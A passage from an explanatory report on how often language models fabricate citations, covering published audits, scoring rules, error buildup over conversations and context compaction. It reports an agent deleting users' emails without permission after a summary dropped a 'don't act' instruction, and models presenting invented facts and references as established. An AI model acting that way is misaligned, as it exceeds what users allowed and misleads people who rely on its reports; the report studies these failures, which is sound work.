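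Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o a link to an arXiv paper from October 2014 and asked for a summary. Without web access, it described Kingma and Ba's Adam paper, which appeared later that year. The trigger was mainly fragments of the link, including some of its digits. GPT-4o named Adam again when a similar link followed a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, and again when the rest of the prompt was gibberish. A few digits were enough for it to name a famous paper from about the right time. The same kind of association could have supplied Kingma and Ba's names for "DeepFM", though no one has tested that reference.

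Olmo's developers have published its training data, so Sun and colleagues could look there for the source of these associations. For each trigger, they calculated the share of training documents containing it that also contained the false wording. Triggers with a higher share tended to reproduce the error more reliably, with a correlation of 0.72. The replacement experiments show that the triggers affect what the model writes, which the correlation alone would not establish.

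### Asking a model to join unrelated fields

A user can also ask a model to connect subjects that have no established connection. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) asked six models how to start building a scientific prediction method that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. In a control prompt, Sato asked only for the similarities and differences between the two subjects. A third prompt combined subjects that fit together more sensibly, with a question about which technical factors matter when craftspeople use aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat exactly).

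Sato collected three replies to the tarot prompt from each model, each in a new session. OpenAI's o3 scored every reply five times on a scale from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 ("pure hallucination or speculation"). DeepSeek-R1 scored highest (9 for a sample reply), followed by DeepSeek's general-purpose model (8 for a sample reply). GPT-4o (7), Gemini 2.0 Flash (7) and o3 (6) were in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2) was lowest. The control prompt produced significantly lower scores than the tarot prompt, and the prompt about crafts produced lower scores still, so joining two subjects did not by itself raise the score. Sato attributes the tarot prompt's higher scores to the forced fusion of incompatible ideas.

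However, the tasks also differed, since the models had to propose a new theory for the tarot prompt but provide an analysis or practical factors for the others. A request to invent something would probably produce more speculation even if the subjects were compatible. The statistics are also weaker than they look because the 15 scores for each model came from only three replies.

A larger problem is that the scale does not distinguish speculation from falsehood. GPT-4o suggested matching hydrogen with the Fool, a card that it associated with beginnings. The user had asked for an analogy, and o3 noted no misstated chemical facts, but the reply still scored 7. DeepSeek, however, said that many tarot cards "already have alchemical ties", giving the Star and aqua regia, a mixture of acids, as an example. According to o3, no such link is documented. If so, DeepSeek fabricated a fact, because it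 presented the connection as already established. Its reply scored 8, only one point more than GPT-4o's.

The sample reply from o3 scored badly, with a 6, even though it proposed a test that could have shown that the method did not work, which was to recruit volunteers and compare the method's predictions with coin flips. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included many of the same correspondences between cards and elements as the other models' replies, but it presented them as symbolic and described tarot's mechanisms as not scientifically testable. The scores may therefore reflect how clearly a model labels its speculation more than how many false statements it makes.

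No human checked the scores, and at least one of o3's explanations contains an error of its own. The stated reason for rejecting the link between the Star and aqua regia is that the acid was discovered long after tarot imagery was fixed. But medieval alchemists already knew of aqua regia, and tarot cards date from the fifteenth century.

Sato acknowledges that human ratings are needed and that these replies differ from fabricated citations. An earlier experiment, *Waking Up an AI* (Sato, 2025), measured changes in how models responded, not whether their statements were true, so it does not supply the missing evidence. It found no significant difference between prompts that fused two ideas and prompts that kept them apart. A later paper, *The Way We Prompt* (2025), describes the hallucination effect as repeatable across models and sessions, but cites Sato's own experiments for this.

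*PhantomBench* (2026) tested seven open models on concepts that do not exist, using four prompts for each concept. The models hallucinated slightly more often when a concept closely resembled a real one (a correlation of 0.21). Hallucination correlated only weakly (0.11) with one measure of how closely the words within a concept were related, and hardly at all with another. Concepts made of unrelated words did not cause more errors, which suggests that mismatched ideas are not the main trigger. The comparison is loose, since asking about a supposed concept is different from asking for a new theory. But it suggests that a model may be at least as likely to go wrong on a plausible combination as on an absurd one, and that a user is less likely to notice the error when the combination is plausible.

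## How often models give false references when asked for them

To measure how often models hallucinate citations, researchers ask them for references on set topics and look up every one. In audits published in 2026, the share of false references ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Much of this spread comes from the researchers' choices, such as how many references they asked for and whether they counted a reference with one wrong author as false.

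### The main audits

Walters and Wilder (2023) ran the best-known early audit, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. According to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. Both models are several generations old, so these figures are only of historical interest.

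Naser tested ten newer models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The main prompts asked for at least eight papers on a topic, either the most influential or the most significant since 2020, and told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed. Software searched for each reference in three scholarly databases. Of 69,557 references, 41.7% failed this check. GPT-5-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, at 56.8%.

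These figures may understate how often the models err when they work from memory. Naser also reports a rate of 74.1% for prompts that asked for recent papers and 55.0% for prompts that asked for influential ones. Both are higher than the overall rate of 41.7%, so that rate can't be an average of these two alone. Naser does not explain the discrepancy. The overall figure may include replies to a separate set of prompts, in which the models only had to pick five papers from a list they were given.

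Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested 13 models in 40 fields of computer science. They named a representative paper from the field, asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, and told the model not to explain or apologize. They extracted 331,809 references and compared only their titles with published works. About half were false, with rates from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. They checked 400 of the references counted as false by hand and confirmed that 392 were. Half of the requests used a setting for web search and step-by-step reasoning, which made no consistent difference to the rates.

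Two other audits varied the request more systematically. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models 144 questions from six fields. Each model had to answer in a paragraph with references, under five sets of instructions. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for references on 50 computer science topics, and checked each reference's authors, title, venue, year and DOI separately.

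| Audit | Request | References checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Short literature reviews on 42 topics | 636 | 18% (GPT-4) and 55% (GPT-3.5) |
| Naser | Mainly eight or more papers on each of 101 topics | 69,557 | 11.4% to 56.8%, by model |
| Xu and colleagues | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 papers in each of 40 fields | 331,809 | 14.2% to 94.9%, by model |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | A paragraph with 5 or 8 references | 17,443 | 15.7% to 54.7%, by model and instructions, with a further 36% to 61% unresolved |
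| Chen and colleagues | 5, 10 or 15 papers on each of 50 topics | 108,000 | 89.5% to 99.6% with at least one error, by model and list length |

Results for the same model also differ between audits. Naser tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, as did Xu and colleagues. DeepSeek's hallucination rate was 28.9% in Naser's audit and 14.7% in Xu and colleagues' (without web search), while Llama's was 33.5% in Naser's and 44.2% in Xu and colleagues'. A user therefore can't look up a single rate for a model and apply it to every request.

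### How the counting rule changes the rate

Suppose a model gives a student ten references and two librarians check them, one only for whether a paper with that title exists and the other for whether every detail is right.

| Reference | What is wrong | Title only | Every detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | One co-author is missing | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | The year is wrong | Pass | Fail |
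| 7 | The conference is wrong | Pass | Fail |
| 8 | All the authors are wrong | Pass | Fail |
| 9 | The title blends two real papers | Fail | Fail |
| 10 | No such paper exists | Fail | Fail |

The first librarian reports that 20% of the references are false and the second reports 60%, though neither has made a mistake. The lower rate is more useful to someone who only wants to find the papers, and the higher one to an editor who has to print the list.

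Chen and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real data. When they asked Qwen2.5-32B for five references at a time, 45.8% of the titles were right, but only 10.5% of the references had every field right. The model's error rate is therefore about 54% if only the title has to be right and about 90% if every field does. Author lists were the main weakness, with only 16.0% correct. Niimi likewise found that GPT-4.1 rarely got co-authors right except for very highly cited papers.

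Most automated audits use a rule somewhere between the two librarians'. They give each reference a score for its resemblance to the closest published record and set a pass mark. Zhao, Tang and Qian calculate theirs as follows:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t, a, y and v measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference counts as existing if s is at least 0.85, fabricated if s is below 0.60 or the search finds no candidate, and unresolved if s falls in between. Naser's score gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, with a pass mark of 80.

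Reference 8 in the student's list has entirely false authors, and its verdict would depend on the audit. Xu and colleagues would accept it because they check only the title, and Naser would accept it with exactly 80 points. Zhao, Tang and Qian would score it 0.80 and call it unresolved. Shi and colleagues would call it fake, because their rule requires only a single mismatch.

The rates also depend on the pass mark. Naser compares titles by the share of words they have in common, so a reference with the right authors and year that leaves out half the words of a long title gets 30 + 20 + 20 = 70 points and fails. Naser lowered the pass mark to 65 to see how much such cases mattered. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 56.8% to 22.8%, and the highest rate for any model was then 23.8%, for Kimi K2.5. Naser also had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between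 65 and 79, and it judged 71 to be genuine. The lower rates are probably a better guide to how often the models named papers that do not exist, because the higher ones also include many real papers with incomplete or slightly garbled details.

Unresolved references create a similar ambiguity. Of the references that Claude Sonnet gave in Zhao, Tang and Qian's basic test, the software classified 38.1% as existing, 15.7% as fabricated and 46.2% as unresolved. It would be accurate to report either that 16% were fabricated or that 62% could not be confirmed. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references from the whole audit by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, but they could not determine the status of the other 15.

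A rate per reference also looks more reassuring than a rate per list. The lowest rate in Naser's audit was 11.4%. If every reference had an independent 11.4% chance of being false, a list of ten would contain at least one false reference about 70% of the time. The true share of affected lists is probably lower, because false references tend to cluster in difficult topics, but a user who plans to rely on the whole list should still expect errors.

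### Obscure topics and recent papers

Models give fewer false references on subjects that people write about often. Linardon and colleagues (2025) tested this in mental health research (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). Naser reports that in that study GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

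Naser found a similar pattern across disciplines. The failure rate was 26.6% for AI, 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that AI researchers post most of their papers and discussions openly online, where developers collect training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The references that passed support this account. For each model, the median paper among them had at least 359 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields, so the models were mostly reproducing references to well-known work.

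The rate of false references is no lower in computer science as a whole. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the average rate across models ranged from 28.8% for research on language to 80.2% for digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 gave false references 21.8% of the time overall but 97.2% of the time on digital libraries. However, each prompt included a representative paper as an example, which may have caused some of these differences. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was false, and the researchers found that most were pieced together from the example in the prompt.

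Recent papers are a particular problem because few other texts mention them, and they may have come out after the model's training data ended. Zhao, Tang and Qian tested this by adding a range of publication years to their basic request, typically covering five years and always ending in 2025. The share of references they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Almost every reference had a date within the requested range, so checking the dates would not have revealed the problem.

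Naser found a similar pattern, with all ten models doing 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent papers than for influential ones. Xu and colleagues did not vary the dates they asked for, but they grouped the references by the publication year the model gave for each. The share of false references rose from 27.6% for the year 2000 to 98.8% for 2025. Several of their models were released in the first half of 2025, so their training data could have included few papers from that year, if any.

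### How many references the user demands

Chen and colleagues asked for lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on every topic. All nine models became less accurate on titles as the lists grew. For Mistral Small, 52.7% of titles were right in lists of 5, 42.5% in lists of 10 and 34.1% in lists of 15. Within a list, accuracy was highest for the first two references and fell sharply after them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model first lists the papers it has memorized best and then runs out of them. Citation style made almost no difference, with less than 4 percentage points between any two of the eight styles they tried.

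Xu and colleagues, however, found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references. The two results could both be right if most of the decline happens early in a list, since Xu and colleagues' shortest lists had ten entries. But the studies also used different models and prompts, which might explain the difference instead.

How soon a model runs out of real references depends on how many it remembers. Zhao, Tang and Qian asked models for either a simple answer with five references or a survey of several approaches with eight. They could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references in the simple answers and 47.5% in the surveys. For the small model Qwen 2.5 14B, the share fell from 9.0% to 2.0%. The two requests also differed in the kind of answer they called for, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for three more references. A broad survey may have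 given Claude more chances to cite well-known papers, while Qwen remembered few for either task.

Letting a model give fewer references may matter as much as the number requested. Naser asked for at least eight papers but also told the models to include only those they were confident about. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references, while every model outside the GPT-5 family gave at least 6,802. GPT-5-mini seems to have kept its error rate low partly by stopping early, much as it abstained on most of the SimpleQA questions. Xu and colleagues did not let models give fewer references than requested, and the full-size GPT-5 gave false references 42.5% of the time without web search. The comparison is loose, since the topics and matching rules also differed, but it suggests that a strict quota can undo a model's tendency to abstain.

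Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied citation requirements by generating 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot and checking the references against three databases. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without citation requirements, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims. An average of nine documents per system is too few to establish a reliable rate for any of them. The results are still a reason not to simply drop the request for sources, because a false claim with no reference is harder to check than a false reference.

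Naser concludes that requests for citations cause hallucinated citations, because the models gave no citations in 3,030 replies to prompts that told them not to cite papers or authors. This result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not how often they would volunteer a false reference in an ordinary conversation.

### Differences between models

Larger models usually gave fewer false references than smaller ones from the same family. In Naser's audit, the rate was 11.4% for GPT-5-mini and 23.3% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 33.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and 49.4% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Open models, whose developers had released their parameters, had almost the same average rate (41.3%) as closed models (42.3%).

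Newer models sometimes give false references more often than older ones. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Both changes are smaller under Naser's lower pass mark, with OpenAI's rate falling from 16.7% to 9.3% and Anthropic's rising from 19.2% to 22.8%. Naser suggests that changes in training data or in safety training may explain the rise, but has no evidence to choose between them.

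Training for reasoning may also weaken recall. Chen and colleagues tested models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. In lists of 15 references, one such model, based on Qwen2.5-14B, got every bibliographic field right for only 0.4% of references, compared with 2.9% for the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-14B. Both models are small, so the result may not apply to the large reasoning models that companies now sell.

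### The newest models

None of these audits tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so they give no rate of false references for the strongest models of late 2026. Extrapolating from older models would be risky, because the rates in the GPT and Haiku families moved in opposite directions. People also often use current models with web search, which reduces false references but does not eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that systems with search fabricated 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

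Tests of general factual knowledge offer indirect evidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card (its report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier 2026 model. The summary includes results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and expressed uncertainty on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Although it answered far more correctly than the older Claude Opus 4.6 (41%), it still gave wrong answers about twice as often as it expressed uncertainty.

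Claude Fable 5, a later model, showed a similar imbalance on AA-Omniscience, an independent test by Artificial Analysis. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the model's release, reports that Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall and on the overall index, which balances recall against invention, but 15th on the non-hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined.

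A model can rank worse than another on that measure and still make fewer false statements. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10, so it invents answers to two-thirds of the questions it could not answer. Another gets 40 right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 36. It invents answers to only 40% of the questions it could not answer, but makes more false statements in total. The first model would probably be the better choice for references on a popular subject, but it would probably invent more on a subject where neither model can give any real papers.

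Published scores for the latest models are even less informative. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first, with 65 points on an index that combines nine tests, including AA-Omniscience. This combined score cannot show how often the model invents facts. OpenAI used an internal hallucination benchmark for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and omitted even the number of test items. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how precise the score is or what it implies for references.

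Even detailed scores on short questions would not directly give a citation rate. A short question has one answer, while a reference combines several facts, some much rarer than others, and a request for ten references repeats the test ten times. A real reference may also be of little use. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's findings from an exercise in which teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards. Anthropic judged it highly capable of supporting a literature review, but criticised it for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance".

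## How errors build up over a long conversation

The audits that asked models for references scored replies to single requests. In a session, a false reference can also affect later replies, and the user may base the next question on it. Researchers have measured false citations directly over conversations of three turns. Longer tests, some of 100 turns, use other tasks such as arithmetic, so they are only indirect evidence about references.

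### A test with three turns

Fan and colleagues built HALLUHARD from 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions came from an earlier study, and a model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams. Another model wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the rest had between 5 and 30.

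The tested model answered an opening question. A second model, acting as the user, then generated a natural follow-up question from the conversation so far, and another after the next reply, for three turns in total. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

An automated judge checked the replies on law, research and medicine. It extracted individual claims and their references, then searched the web up to five times per claim, stopping when it had enough evidence. It opened the sources, including PDF files, and selected the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checked whether the reference matched a real work and whether that work supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, but an admission of uncertainty did not.

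The judge was strict enough to reject one reference to a physics article for giving the pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645, and it also failed claims that a source only partly supported. On the ten research replies that two students checked by hand, it agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content. Most disagreements about content concerned how closely a claim had to follow the wording of its source, so the content figures depend partly on how close a match the judge required.

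Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge looked for fabricated facts instead. It failed a whole reply if the code installed or imported a package that does not exist, or called an invented function, such as "read_jsonl" from the data library pandas.

### Rates with and without web search

Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each reply in 100 conversations each on law, research and medicine, and judged every reply in 200 programming conversations. The table shows some of the results. The average mixes two measures, because the programming figures are percentages of replies and the others are percentages of claims.

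| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
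| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

Web search about halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5, from 60.0% to 30.2%, mostly through large gains in research and medicine. But with search, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. These models all date from the second half of 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the differences between conditions are now more useful than the rates themselves.

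Reasoning before answering reduced hallucinations in some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus's rate stayed near 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, and more detailed replies contain more claims that can be wrong.

On research questions, unsupported claims were more common than faulty references. Without search, 38.6% of Opus's claims had a faulty reference, and about another 45% cited a real work that did not support them. Search reduced these shares to 7.0% and about 23%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search cut faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims that cited a real work without support from it barely changed, from about 47% to 46%. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found,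 and that GPT cited research papers more often while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. A user who checked only whether GPT-5.2's references existed would have found that nearly all of them did when it used search, and could easily have placed too much trust in the claims citing them.

### What changed between turns

The hallucination rate rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine, and fell in programming. Fan and colleagues often saw the same false reference in several replies, so they attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. For the seven models they checked on the research questions, the share of false first-turn references that reappeared later ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166).

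Only 10 of Opus's 256 false first-turn references reappeared in later turns, so unless it gave far fewer references in those turns, nearly all of its false references there were new. Earlier mistakes might still have made new ones more likely, but counting repeats does not show that.

The questions also changed as the conversations went on. Programming conversations began with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the model fewer chances to invent facts. Narrowing a research conversation could give it more chances, because the questions move from well-known findings to details that few texts mention. Fan and colleagues did not hold question difficulty constant, so harder follow-ups may explain some of the rise.

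HALLUHARD also covers only three turns, while someone drafting a literature review may exchange dozens of messages with a model. Its results can't show whether the hallucination rate keeps rising, levels off or falls once the work turns to editing.

### Self-conditioning

A model can make more errors after reading its own earlier errors, a tendency known as self-conditioning. One likely cause is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text consistently with what came before, so wrong answers in the text make another wrong answer more likely.

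In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how errors build up, using a task that requires no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake was not counted again at later turns. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Accuracy then declined, and within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

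The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the models' earlier errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The edited histories differed only in how many answers were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller models had become less accurate because of the conversation's length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell for both large and small models.

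Reasoning versions of Qwen3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were however as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training with rewards for correct results may weaken these models' habit of continuing a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new answer more independently. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn was less effective, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Keeping only the latest turns in the context helped, but this task needs only the latest total, while most conversations need more of the earlier turns.

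Despite this result, reasoning models can still repeat false references. In HALLUHARD, GPT-5.2 repeated 12.5% of its false references with reasoning and 20.5% without it, but GPT-5 repeated more with reasoning (9.4%) than without it (5.4%). One possible reason is that a model can recompute a sum from the word list in its context, but it can't work out the name of a journal that it never learned, so the false name in its earlier reply may be the only one it has.

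The running total also differs from a bibliography because each step depends on the one before, whereas a wrong author in one reference does not force an error in the next. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed AI agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is often subjective.

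### Removing the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies cause later errors, removing them from the context should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-5.2, answered the same messages with the full history and with shortened versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers as good as those from the full history, and sometimes better. Keeping only the previous exchange also often worked well. About 36% of the later messages made sense without any history.

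The researchers also looked for "context pollution", in which something from an earlier reply wrongly shapes a later one. In one conversation, a user received code for one method of plotting data and then asked for a different method, but the model carried over a setting that suited only the first. Claude Haiku 4.5 examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found pollution in 14.3% of them, affecting 39% of the conversations. In 27 replies, GPT-5.2 repeated a false fact from earlier or treated it as true.

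To test whether length was responsible, Huang and colleagues took the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of pollution and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. GPT-5.2 answered again, and Haiku found no pollution in any of the new replies. This is good evidence that the content of the old replies caused the problem, but the result is partly true by definition, because a model can't repeat a false fact that has been removed from the conversation. The test did not check whether the new replies contained new false facts.

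Removing a model's earlier replies from the context makes it harder for the user to discuss them. In one of the conversations, a user asked for in-text citations and later complained that "the second one is not working", and then that another reference was no good either. Without its earlier reply, the model could not have identified which references the user meant. Correcting a false reference therefore requires keeping it in the context, where the model may repeat it.

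Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested how seeing its own earlier replies affects a model's accuracy on 48 mathematics problems, each with a single right answer. The model received each problem in pieces over four to nine turns. In one version it saw its earlier replies as well as the user's messages, and in the other it saw only the user's messages. Keeping the replies lowered GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama 4 Scout's fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The models often replied before they had all the information, so the results may apply more to a user who reveals a topic gradually than to one who asks for more papers on a settled topic.

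### Whether length itself does harm

Longer conversations are not necessarily worse. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test and allowed them to answer "I don't know". They asked each question either on its own or as the last turn of a conversation with 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were routine confirmations unrelated to the question, discussion of related topics, talk of invented things with similar names, or the same talk with hints towards the wrong answer.

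In most cases, extra turns either made no difference or helped. Phi-4-mini gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as all four kinds of conversation grew longer. DeepSeek-7B improved in three and did not change significantly with misleading hints. Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate model on single questions, improved with routine confirmations and did not change significantly with related topics or invented things. With misleading hints, however, it became less accurate and said "I don't know" less often as the conversation grew.

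These results suggest that additional turns do not always reduce accuracy. They are consistent with Sinha and colleagues' tests using edited histories, in which large models stayed accurate for 100 turns if the earlier answers were right. The test by Neergaard and colleagues is limited evidence about citations, because they scored only the final turn and a yes-or-no answer is much easier to get right than a full reference. A model that gives 20 references before the last question has many more chances to make an error that leads to others than one that has confirmed some routine instructions.

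Şenol found much worse results in conversations of 100 turns. The user reported events such as deliveries to a warehouse or payments from a budget, and asked a question about the current state at each turn. Three models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly but only about 10% after turn 20. Accuracy fell almost as far in conversations that stayed easy throughout, so the difficulty of the questions does not explain the drop. When the model instead received a correct summary of the current state with each new message, it answered 65% to 71% of questions after turn 20 correctly.

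The summary was shorter than the history, contained none of the model's earlier replies and was always correct, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. The models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B) are also much weaker than current ones. As with the running total, one missed delivery can make every later answer about that warehouse wrong, but a false reference usually doesn't affect the others, so we shouldn't expect citation accuracy to collapse in the same way.

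One side result may generalize better than the main one. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, Şenol asked it each question several times and compared the replies. Their wording became slightly more alike, and their reasoning contradicted itself only a little more often than at the start. A reader could not have told from the style of the later replies that most of them were wrong.

### What compaction loses and adds

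When a session grows too long for the model's context window, the model may have to work from a summary, a step called compaction. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain that most AI agents store the full transcript but stop sending it to the model after compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is then missing from every later step, and the next summary builds on this one. Agents don't summarize the full transcript again for every question, mainly because of the cost. They estimate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take more than 26 minutes.

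Summarizing the conversation is difficult because the model has to write the summary before anyone knows what the user will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one person sends a single message to another, who must then answer a question the sender has not seen. The shortest message that keeps errors below a given level is also the shortest summary that does.

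They applied the theory to Anthropic's compaction service. They put 15,000 items into the context and stated that every later question would be about whether a particular item was among them. After compaction, the answers were little better than random guesses and far worse than those from a standard data structure of the same size. Asking whether a paper has already been cited is the same kind of question. No ordinary session has 15,000 references, though, and a summary could easily hold a full list of 30 if the model copied it.

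Instructions can also be lost when a long session is compacted into a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it "don't act until I tell you to". Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In a larger test, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average, and fewer as the history grew longer. A separate program that stored instructions outside the summary preserved more than 90%. A researcher might lose an instruction such as "cite only the papers I uploaded" in the same way, and would have no reason to notice until an unfamiliar reference appeared.

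Summaries also gain content that was never in the history. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the instructions that 29 agent systems use for writing summaries. In 21 of the systems, these call for decisions or next steps as well as a record of events, so the model has to interpret the session while condensing it. Min and Chen also examined 26,881 entries in summaries from one widely used system, OpenClaw. Up to 17.9% had no source in the previous summary or the agent's tool outputs. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers, 21.0% for decisions and 67.7% for tasks still to do.

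The agent could not tell unsupported entries in its summary from established facts. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary left out the friend's request and kept only the instruction to send the list, so the agent sent every title it had, including ones the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that followed a specific summary entry, and only 4 of those 29 entries had support.

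The low figure for identifiers suggests that a DOI in a summary usually comes from the history. But it doesn't measure how many DOIs the summary left out, or whether those it kept were right to begin with. It may be harder to spot when a summary drops a note of uncertainty. Suppose a model writes that a 2019 paper probably found a certain effect, and adds that it has not checked. If the summary includes only the claim that the paper found the effect, the model will read that guess as fact from then on. None of these studies counted how often this happens to citations. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and tasks in OpenClaw's summaries appeared again in the next summary, so some inventions of this kind may be short-lived. But each summary contained about four such entries, most of them new.

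Compaction can also remove errors. The one-sentence summaries that Huang and colleagues tested left out most of what the model had written, including its mistakes, and the answers were often no worse. Şenol recommends keeping the facts a task depends on in a verified record outside the conversation and sending that record with each request. For a literature review, the record could be a list of references that the user has already checked. This would avoid relying on the model's memory or summary of the list, but it is untested for citations.

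### The chance of an error in thirty citations

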